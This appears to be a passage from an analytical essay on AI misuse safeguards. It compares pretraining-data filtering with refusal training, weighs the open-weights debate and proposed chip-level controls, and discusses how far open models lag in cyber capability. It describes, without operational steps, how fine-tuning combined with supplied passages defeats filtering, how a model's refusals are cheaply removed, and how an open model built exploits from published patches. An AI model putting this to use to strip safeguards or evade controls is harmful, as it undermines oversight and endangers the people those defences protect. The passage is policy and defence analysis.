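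Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data leaves little knowledge for an attacker to recover, whereas a model trained to refuse still has that knowledge. Filtering is therefore more like leaving a circuit out of a chip than switching it off. Unlike a finished chip, though, a filtered model can be given what it lacks, because a user can supply new text. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the relevant passage. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous material, helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages.

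O'Brien and colleagues also say that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and that someone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get. The collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might need rarer expertise. A state laboratory that already has the experts would face a lower barrier.

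Their models were also small, handled only text and were weaker than others of their size, so the result may not hold for a model that can work out missing facts. Filtering seems to suit precise knowledge that appears in few documents. It has not worked well against general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data. Filtering out hacking would probably also make a model worse at ordinary programming, because the skills overlap so much.

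A company that hosts a model could combine filtering with a licence. It would leave the dangerous material out of training and let only trusted customers connect the model to a database that contains it. Other customers would then gain much less by tricking the model, because they couldn't reach the database holding the missing facts.

### The dispute over open weights

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models could make AI less safe. He cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. For most other countries, a downloaded model is the only way to have AI that doesn't depend on a foreign company. The suspension of Fable two months after the paper came out in April showed how suddenly a foreign customer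 can lose access.

Gomes expects people who can't get models openly to get them from smugglers, unofficial services or countries with weaker rules, where nobody can monitor them. His evidence includes a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 percent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that some people get around bans, but those employees were mostly avoiding an employer's policy on public chatbots, so the survey is weak evidence of what governments or criminals would do without open-weight models.

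Another argument for openness is that users can adapt the models and collaborate on them more easily, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Outside researchers can also examine them directly, which is why O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models. The main argument against openness is that a developer who discovers a danger after release can't recall the copies.

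Gomes would keep open weights but put controls in the chips that run them. He proposes three rules to start with:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
2. The most capable models run only on approved machines, in a way that prevents unauthorised copies.
3. Chips report regularly that they are following the rules, and lose some of their abilities if they stop.

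These rules don't fit Gomes's own account of the problem very well. He points out that the most dangerous changes to a model, such as removing its refusals, take negligible computing. A record of large training runs would miss them. He also notes that small models now run on ordinary PCs, which would have none of the special chips. The second rule would address copying, but a model that runs only on approved machines is no longer open in the way that matters to a country without approval.

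Gomes accepts that older chips would escape the rules for years. He compares this to the gradual ban on gases that damage the ozone layer, which worked even though old equipment such as refrigerators stayed in use. Old AI chips are more of a problem than old refrigerators, because the chips can run newly released models.

### What a few months are worth

If open-weight models soon match the best hosted ones, restrictions on hosted models only delay misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, the *Open-weight models* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The two sources used different tests and models,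 so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. On a broader measure of ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of the year.

Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that arguing over who may use Mythos no longer makes much difference. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. But delaying access can still be valuable if defenders use the time to prepare.

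Suppose a program has 900 flaws that only the newest model can find, and its makers repair 100 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after six and a half months, 250 flaws remain. If they get it after four, 500 remain. A lock that delays copying helps a game publisher because customers buy the game in the meantime, but delaying attackers' access to a model helps only to the extent that defenders repair flaws in that time.

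There is some evidence that undiscovered bugs are running out. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says that each generation of Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Mozilla still found bugs about twice as fast with Mythos 5.2 as with Mythos 5.1, so they had not run out by November.

Finding a flaw doesn't by itself protect users. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a repair before the updated browser reaches the public. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had used such repairs to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The published repairs showed where the flaws were, so the attacker didn't need a model that could find them.

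For Mozilla, part of the value of a head start depends on how fast it can get updates to users. The head start is least useful to owners of devices that no longer get updates, such as an old router whose maker has stopped supporting it and whose lock blocks replacement firmware.
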